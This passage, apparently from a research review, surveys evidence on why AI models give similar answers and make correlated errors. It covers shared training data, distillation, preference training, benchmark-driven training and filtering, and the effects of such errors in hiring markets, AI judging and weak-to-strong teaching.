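Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, travel and the internet, and answers about time were among the least varied. Across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

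Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scoring matches human preferences, using 31,250 human judgements with 25 people judging each item. Scores from language models and from reward models, the models that score answers during training, matched the average human rating less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore favour one of several equally good answers, and training on its scores could make the others rarer. They did not test whether this is why different models write alike.

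### Comparisons with people

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers as a group might favour the metaphor too. The metaphor data include no human comparison, but *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) provides one on different tasks. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models from about 2024. Their main analysis used seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the result.

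Wenger and Kenett compared people and models on three tests: listing unusual uses for an object such as a fork, building a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and naming ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They scored the originality of each person and model, then measured the distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers. In the table, a higher number means more originality or a greater distance.

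| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chains | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Each model was about as original as the people, but the models were much more like one another than the people were. Someone who sees only one model's answers can't notice this similarity.

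Models might look alike only because they format their answers the same way. Wenger and Kenett checked this by keeping only the one-word answers to the question about unusual uses. The distance between models rose to 0.71 and the distance between people to 0.85. A clear difference remained, but the gap shrank by about half, which suggests that the form of the answers had more than the small effect Wenger and Kenett attribute to it.

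Sharing a developer made little difference on the same test. Five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the unrelated models. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and original and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.49. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the standard instruction used in the main tests, "You are a helpful assistant".

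The test that asks for a list of unrelated words has only one version, so the seven models give just 21 pairs to compare, which is a small sample. The people also differed in age and background, while the models all received identical instructions. In ordinary use, people describe their own circumstances in their own words, which could make the answers they receive more varied than these tests suggest. However, the result does not depend on unusual participants. People who had taken the same tests in person, mostly before chatbots became common, showed broadly similar variety.

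### Evidence of growing variety

The most encouraging trend comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers in Copenhagen. The researchers tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 and several generations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They used 200 differently worded requests for information on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and an algorithm grouped claims with the same meaning.

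To measure variety, they used a formula from ecology,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, D is only about 1.2. The researchers also adjusted the size of each sample so that it covered a similar share of what the model would say if asked indefinitely.

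Variety increased from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but the first 40 pages of a Google search on each topic averaged 3,110. Large models gave less varied answers than small ones. Letting a model consult search results before answering increased variety considerably.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models inevitably become more repetitive. But it concerns the range of claims each model makes, not the differences between models. Two models could both double their range and still make the same claims. If they use the same search engine, each may become more varied while drawing on the same pages. The measure also counts false claims, so a model can score higher by inventing facts. That may be one reason small models scored higher.

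Wright and colleagues found signs of a common slant among the models. They compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more. For the other three, there was no significant difference. The researchers asked their questions in English. They also averaged these results over all the models, so individual models may differ.

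Measurements of newer models show no consistent trend in similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 newer models, answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, close to Jiang and colleagues' finding for older models. For models from 2024 to 2026, Qiu and colleagues' two measures of the distance between models show opposite trends. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts intended to elicit more creative ideas. Some made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still proposed similar solutions, most of them involving digital technology.

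Wenger and Kenett cite an earlier study of ten models from four families that found little similarity in their biases when answering questions. Models also interpret the same request differently. Of the 750 answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models, 132 offered a choice of several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 different metaphors in the whole set, 26 appeared only in such lists. Asking one of those five models would have been a better way to find an alternative to the river metaphor than asking several of the others.

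## Separating benchmarks from other causes of similarity

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tend to get the same forecasting questions wrong, and in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers three possible reasons: the companies train on much of the same internet text, they train their models on human preferences in similar ways, and they all use transformers. It does not test any of them. Kim and colleagues found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but such models often also share training data. Separating the causes requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and researchers have run some for several of the possible causes.

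### Overlapping training data

GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on Wikipedia, collections of books and parts of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. If that text contains an error or leaves something out, every model trained on it can end up with the same error or gap.

Bommasani's team tested the effect of shared data on errors, using German loan records and American census data. From the census data, they trained three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from different samples of the same size. The team then divided the rate at which all the models were wrong about the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10% of people, independent errors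 would overlap for 1% of people, so if both models are wrong about 3%, the ratio is 3.

Sharing the sample generally raised this ratio, although the models' error rates were almost the same in both conditions. The difference in the ratio disappeared as the samples grew. Two very large samples from one source contain much the same information even if no record appears in both. Giving each developer a separate part of the web would therefore probably do little to make language models fail differently, but using different kinds of sources might do more.

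A second set of experiments gave mixed results. Image models built on CLIP, a large pretrained network, failed together less often than models trained from scratch on a smaller set of celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of the smaller dataset, and that CLIP's broader training helped the other models avoid them.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data two networks shared, from none to all of it. They compared the networks' representations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally for each input. With few exceptions, the representations became more alike as the overlap increased, in both image classifiers and small language models. This is experimental evidence that shared data makes models more alike, but the models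 tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

### Shared architecture

Among image models, *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture best predicted similar representations. Transformers formed one cluster and convolutional networks, an older design, formed another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) instead tested whether two image models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on others. The training objective mattered most for this consistency, and architecture made little difference. Both studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

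*Training the Untrainable* (2024) took two networks with the same simple architecture and, during training, pushed the representations of one towards those of a convolutional network and the representations of the other towards those of a transformer. The two networks ended up with the same error consistency with each other as the convolutional network and the transformer had. Architecture therefore influences which errors a network makes, but a network with one architecture can learn another architecture's pattern of errors.

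Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon language model that uses the Mamba architecture with several transformers. The Mamba model was more similar to Falcon's own transformer than to the Llama and Mistral transformers. This suggests that data and finetuning affect similarity more than architecture does, but the evidence is only correlational and comes from a handful of models.

### Distillation

Distillation can spread one model's habits between companies because it requires only the model's answers, not access to its inner workings. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that the average embedding similarity between a student's answers and its teacher's rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen model and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama model. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students of one teacher stayed close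 to the teacher and differed very little from one another, but they had little room to differ because they started from identical parameters and learned from identical answers.

Experiments have firmly established the effect of distillation, but how much distillation takes place has not been well established. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports high degrees of distillation in most of the language models it tested, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao among the exceptions. But it infers distillation partly from the similarity of the models' responses, so it can't show that distillation caused that similarity.

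Using several teachers may help less than developers expect. Jiang and colleagues point out that combining teachers adds little variety if they already give similar answers to open-ended questions. Benchmarks may also have an indirect influence if developers pick the top-ranked model as a teacher, but none of these experiments tests this.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give useful answers. This stage, called post-training, often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that studies most consistently identify post-training as the main reason models' answers lack variety.

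In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared model-written reviews of 742 books with readers' reviews from Goodreads. For each book, they used ten human reviews and asked each model to write ten. A classifier then scored every review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table shows how many books had an average score above 0.95.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
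|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before post-training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 finetuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on human preferences | 82.1% |

All three models started from the same pretrained network, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them. But Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data as well as by different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure to 58.1%, still far above the human figure.

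The study measures variety within each model. That variety can fall even as models become less alike, for example if one comes to solve every equation by algebra and another by drawing graphs. In the book reviews, however, the models narrowed in the same direction, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both almost entirely positive about every book.

Goel and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that models trained to follow instructions make more similar mistakes than models that have only been pretrained. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, however, found more signs of distillation in pretrained models and suggests that finetuning can reduce homogenisation. The two studies measure different things, and Goel and colleagues' measure is more relevant to shared failure.

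Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by running the model's code. The reward is usually the same for every correct solution, so it does not encourage the model to keep producing the rarer ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that this training substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes and with two training algorithms. A modified method increased both variety and accuracy, so better performance does not require this loss of variety.

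*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains how to tell this narrowing apart from ordinary learning. It counts only valid, correct solutions and calculates the effective number of methods, N, with the same formula that Wright and colleagues used for the variety of claims. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra on 20% of attempts and by geometry on another 20%, so N is 2. If training raises both to 40%, N is still 2 and the model has improved without narrowing. If training instead raises algebra to 72% and cuts geometry to 8%, the model still succeeds on 80% of attempts, but N falls to about 1.4.

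A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem, which would make it weak evidence.

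The evidence on verifiable rewards is experimental, but it concerns variety within a single model. Verifiable rewards are also hard to separate from benchmarks as a cause, because a set of problems with an automatic checker is very nearly a benchmark that the model trains on.

### Convergence on the truth

Good models may be similar because they represent the same world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they differ in architecture, data, or whether they handle text or images.

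The main evidence came from neighbour overlap. For a photograph of a beagle, a researcher lists the pictures each network represents as most similar and counts how many appear on both lists. Other measures compare how all the pictures are arranged, including how far the dogs are from the cats and the cars. Two networks can place the same pictures closest to the beagle but have different distances between these larger groups.

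*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that network size distorts both kinds of measure. The similarity expected by chance changes with a network's width. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match looks better by luck alone. The researchers estimated these effects by shuffling the data and corrected for them. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

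Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

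*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports the most damaging result for the hypothesis. Networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing about the world, had more similar representations than trained ones, so much of the similarity must come from the architecture. Among trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. We would expect the opposite if a common grasp of the truth made models alike.

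Even if the hypothesis is right, it mainly explains why models share correct answers. Two models that had both reached the truth would share no errors, except where an answer key is wrong. Models that haven't reached it might share errors because they learned from the same misleading text, but then the cause is shared data. The evidence for convergence is correlational, and the idea that truth drives it remains a conjecture.

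### Training on the test task

Benchmarks can influence a model during training, as well as when developers choose between finished versions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on a test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the kind of task the test contains. Many developers do the second openly. The pretraining data for Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions and answers, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like questions and answers.

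The researchers compared 56 pretrained models from before and after November 2023, when such practices began to appear in technical reports. They fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones pretrained with the same computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

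They then finetuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

Changing the question format showed what the newer models had learned. In one format, the prompt lists the possible answers and the model picks one. In the other, the prompt leaves them out, and researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

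| Test | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school-level questions) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had mostly improved at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know much more than the older ones. Finetuning older models on the practice material gave them a similar advantage, which is strong experimental evidence that such training can account for the gap. Many developers had evidently taught their models the same skill, which matters more in tests than elsewhere. The study did not measure whether this made the models' errors more alike.

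*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, finetuning a separate copy of every model for every benchmark (1,464 copies in all) and comparing the rankings. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without this finetuning and about 88% of the time with it. After finetuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores.

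*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a short round of reinforcement learning without practice data similarly brought two mathematics rankings into agreement. The models had apparently differed more in familiarity with the tests than in mathematical ability.

Some of the variety in models' strengths therefore comes from developers preparing for different tests, or unequally for the same ones. If they all prepared equally for every test, their models would differ mainly in overall ability. This would homogenise the pattern of scores, but not necessarily the errors.

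### Data and practice tasks chosen with benchmarks in mind

Like the Olmo 3 team, other teams have used benchmarks to choose training data. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures through extensive benchmark trials. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained a simple classifier to predict those scores for the whole collection, and kept the top 10% of the text.

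This means that shared data can itself be partly a result of benchmarks. Suppose two developers start from the same web crawl and each keep a tenth of it. If they choose at random, only about 10% of one developer's documents will also be in the other's collection, but if they use the same filter, all of them will. A study that held the data constant would then miss part of the effect of benchmarks. The filtering is well documented, but its effect on similarity between models is an inference from the data-sharing experiments.

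The same could happen with AI agents, which learn by attempting tasks in simulated workplaces. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, to find exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this guards against memorised answers, but developers can still build practice tasks of the same general type as a popular test. If many did so, their agents might neglect the same kinds of work, though this is conjecture for now.

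### Would a different benchmark have produced different models?

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether image recognition would have developed differently without ImageNet. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could. It has none of ImageNet's categories, its pictures come from a web crawl, and no human checked the labels. A classifier could tell which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

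They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, from AlexNet to recent transformers, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy was lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over AlexNet were almost proportional to those on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. Rankings also held in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which tested existing models on newly collected images. In one version of the new test, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place.

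This is good evidence that ImageNet's peculiarities did not lead the field to designs that suit only ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because all nine architectures had already succeeded on ImageNet. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, developers often tested designs on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and moved only the promising ones to ImageNet. A design that would have done well on ImageNet but failed on CIFAR-10 might never have become well known enough to be one of the nine.

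Salaudeen and Hardt also compared the models' accuracy, not which errors they made. If methods rank in the same order on very different benchmarks, developers who each pick their own benchmark will still keep the same methods. ImageNot therefore weakens the case against any particular benchmark but leaves open whether selecting on benchmarks in general makes methods less diverse.

The agreement between rankings also has limits. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which ImageNet rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller, older datasets. *ImageNet Performance No Panacea* reports that a Stanford team finetuned ImageNet models to read X-rays and found no correlation between the models' accuracy on ImageNet and their accuracy on X-rays. At least for medical images, a different benchmark might well have favoured different models.

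### An experiment to isolate the effect

Researchers could test this directly by giving many development teams the same data, architecture and computing budget, and varying only the benchmark they optimise for. For example, 40 teams could work separately, four on each of ten benchmarks. Each team could change the training settings, the order of the data and the finetuning, and choose which version of its model to submit. The researchers would then test all 40 models on tasks unlike any of the benchmarks.

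Sixty pairs of models would have shared a benchmark and 720 would not. Suppose every model fails on 20% of the new questions. If failures were independent, two models would both fail on 4%. If pairs with different benchmarks both fail on 8% and pairs with the same benchmark on 10%, sharing a benchmark adds two percentage points. The other four points above the 4% baseline come from the common data and architecture and from some questions being harder than others.

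The ten benchmarks would have to rank models differently, or the teams would in effect be optimising for the same score. Another group of teams could submit a version chosen at random, to show the effect of selecting on any benchmark. The researchers could also repeat the experiment and let teams filter their own data. If sharing a benchmark then had a larger effect, the increase would show how much of that effect comes from the choice of data.

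Li and colleagues ran something close to this on a small scale. They made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, and trained pairs of identical networks on the same images with different labels. The pairs ranged from one network classifying shapes and the other digits, to both classifying all three features. The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar the networks' representations became. But the labels also became more detailed, from 8 or 10 categories to 800, so part of the effect may come from the detail. A pair in which both networks learned only shapes would have helped to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of detail. The experiment also varied the training labels, not the score used to choose between networks, and it did not compare the networks' errors.

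Mania and colleagues did compare errors in their search over network designs, described earlier. They found that selecting weakly on a score had no visible effect, but they did not have a second group selected on a different score.

Researchers could get a partial answer with fairly little compute by using Zhang and colleagues' method. They could finetune a Llama model and a Qwen model for the same benchmark, finetune copies of the same two models for different benchmarks, and give both pairs a third test. If the first pair shared more errors at the same accuracy, the shared benchmark task would be the likely reason, because both pairs started from the same models.

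## What correlated errors do in hiring, judging and forecasting

Most research on the effects of correlated errors concerns hiring, where one applicant faces many decision-makers, or tasks in which one AI model checks or teaches another. The harms in these studies usually come from everyone using the same model or from different models being similar, and benchmarks contribute at most indirectly.

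### When competing firms share an algorithm

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms choose from the same applicants. Each can rank them with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had used human evaluators.

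Suppose there are three applicants, two equally good and one unsuitable. A firm's own evaluator ranks the unsuitable applicant first 10% of the time and second 40% of the time. The algorithm never ranks her first, and ranks her second 38% of the time. The order of the two good applicants is random. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable applicant.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
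|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 18.5% | 20% |
| The algorithm | 8.6% | 19% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns. But if both firms adopt it, each has a 19% chance of a bad hire, compared with 18.5% if both had kept their own evaluators. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take its second choice, who is unsuitable 38% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm often has a different favourite who is still available, and its risk is 27%.

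The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples, sharing reduced the total quality of hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm got a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing never does harm. But they can also construct cases in which sharing lowers the value of the hires from above their wages to below them.

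This harm comes from firms using the same algorithm. A benchmark contributes to it only if the firms chose that algorithm for its rank. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) describes farms choosing a source of fertilizer advice this way, in a model that relies on assumed costs.

### Why applicants may gain

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to many firms and to applicants who prefer some firms to others. Each firm estimates an applicant's value with some random error. This error is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm, but separate for each firm if they evaluate applicants themselves.

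The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work whether or not firms share a hiring algorithm. If firms share one, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take her favourite. If they evaluate applicants separately, she may get offers from only one or two firms that she doesn't much like. On average, applicants therefore get jobs they like better when firms share an algorithm.

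Firms do worse when they share an algorithm, for much the same reason as in the two-firm model. Suppose Alice is a stronger applicant than Bob, but a single evaluation puts Bob ahead 25% of the time. When many firms evaluate them separately, each applicant's prospects depend on their best score, because one good score is enough to get a job. As the number of firms grows, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's approaches zero, provided that very large errors are rare enough. The firms together then hire almost exactly the best applicants, although they share no information. If they all use the same algorithm, Bob still ranks ahead of Alice 25% of the time, however many firms there are.

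When firms share an algorithm, some strong applicants are therefore more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get nothing. Sharing also makes extra applications pointless, since every firm sees the same score, and this helps people who can't apply widely. Peng and Garg assume that all firms value the same qualities, and they don't consider algorithms biased against a particular group.

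Hedden and Raghavan answer the claim that monoculture shuts more people out by pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, a given applicant comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible shared rankings. With two separate algorithms, she gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. Her risk is one in three in both cases.

Whether sharing one algorithm shuts out a whole group depends on the algorithms available. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If none of them does, sharing guarantees that no group is shut out, whereas separate algorithms could still exclude one by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm determines the outcome, but they accept that sharing one wastes information that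 several would provide.

Their reply is convincing for jobs, but it doesn't cover every kind of decision. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain score has no fixed number of loans to give. If banks use different models, more people will get a loan from at least one bank than if they all use the same model.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The best data on real hiring come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of the screening company pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, pymetrics screened about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

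Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games intended to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The models recommend 58% of applicants on average, and employers are unlikely to consider the rest.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42% would have produced figures of roughly 3% and 0.02%. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position.

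Although 42 models served more than one company, very few of these applicants applied to two companies that used the same model, so most of the overlap must come from similarities between models or from the information they share. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against her in every application she makes during that time.

These repeated rejections are not necessarily errors. The baseline treats all applicants as equally suitable, but someone who would do badly in most of the jobs should expect many rejections even from excellent models. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. The same problem arises with benchmark questions, which differ in difficulty.

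Bommasani and colleagues tried to check the baseline against an earlier experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess of these rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening. But Kline, Rose and Walters made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so their data lacked the differences in quality that would lead many employers to reject the same real people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from the algorithms.

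The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. The least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations, but would still have had about a one in three chance of rejection by all ten models if they had applied to ten at random.

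In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs linked to their actual choices through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. People actually submitted an average of 1.24 applications through pymetrics, though they may have applied for jobs elsewhere. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a human recruiter.

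Hedden and Raghavan would object that the pymetrics study counts failures at the screening stage, not lost jobs. If employers still filled the same number of posts, the jobs went to other applicants. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, has argued elsewhere that people who never reach a human reviewer have not had a real chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting through a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

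The records also show racial disparities in individual positions. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is significantly below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. No group fell below that threshold across all applications combined. But Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all their applications, and Asian applicants fell below it in 5.3%. These disparities arise within individual models, so they would be a problem even if the models' errors were unrelated.

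If the repeated rejections did harm, the harm came from similar models that pymetrics supplied, all using the same game results. Benchmarks had no obvious role, because pymetrics fitted each model to a client's own employees.

### Systems from different companies

Using another vendor doesn't always solve the problem. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems that recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text between 2020 and 2022. For each task they compared three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using 11 datasets in all. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed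 on 12.9%.

When one system improved, it rarely helped the people whom every system failed. Inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. On one dataset, Amazon's text system corrected 78 of these shared failures in a year and created 78 new ones.

Hard inputs could produce the same pattern, since an input that all three systems get wrong is likely to be difficult to fix. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone would explain their results only if about a quarter of inputs were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They also found faces that all three systems misclassified even though most or all human labellers agreed on the emotion. Difficulty is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The companies disclosed too little for the researchers to test whether shared data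 or designs explained the rest.

Human experts also fail together. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than those of two AI models. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together at a rate 8.2% above what would be expected if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin the rate was 1.5% below. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

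Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which firms screen résumés with language models. All the firms in a market had the same job description, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the 20% who got no interview were presumably a poor fit for the job.

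In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. The results matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of getting a job, whereas it increased the chance sevenfold when firms ranked people at random.

Kim and colleagues also compared the hires with human ratings of how well each person suited the job. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

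This is the closest the hiring research comes to testing what happens when firms choose models by benchmark score. The simulated firms didn't choose that way, but firms that did would probably end up with much the same models. On this evidence, they would hire better people than firms that chose a varied set at random. However, the comparison with human ratings covered only 30 applicants and 15 jobs.

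### AI models as judges

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge would also get right. The two also give the same wrong answer to 10 questions. If the judge marks by its own answers, the weaker model scores 65, five points too many. If their errors were unrelated, it would score about 51.

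Kim and colleagues used models on the HELM leaderboard as judges and found that each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The researchers measured the similarity between judge and model separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models score higher and are also more like the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

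A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation would be that a judge model marks an answer correct when it contains an error the judge would also make. Either way, picking a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a fair result.

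The immediate harm comes from similarity between models, but here benchmarks could make it worse. Some leaderboards, including ArenaHard, use AI judges. If a judge overrates models that share its mistakes, developers who compete for high scores have a reason to keep those mistakes, which could leave their models with the same errors. Neither study tested whether developers' models change in this way.

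### One model teaching another

Similarity also matters when one model labels the training data for another. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model that has learned a task teaches a larger one that hasn't. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the teacher's accuracy was 79.2%, and training on its labels raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%.

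The student model gained more when it and its teacher had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between the models' similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between them.

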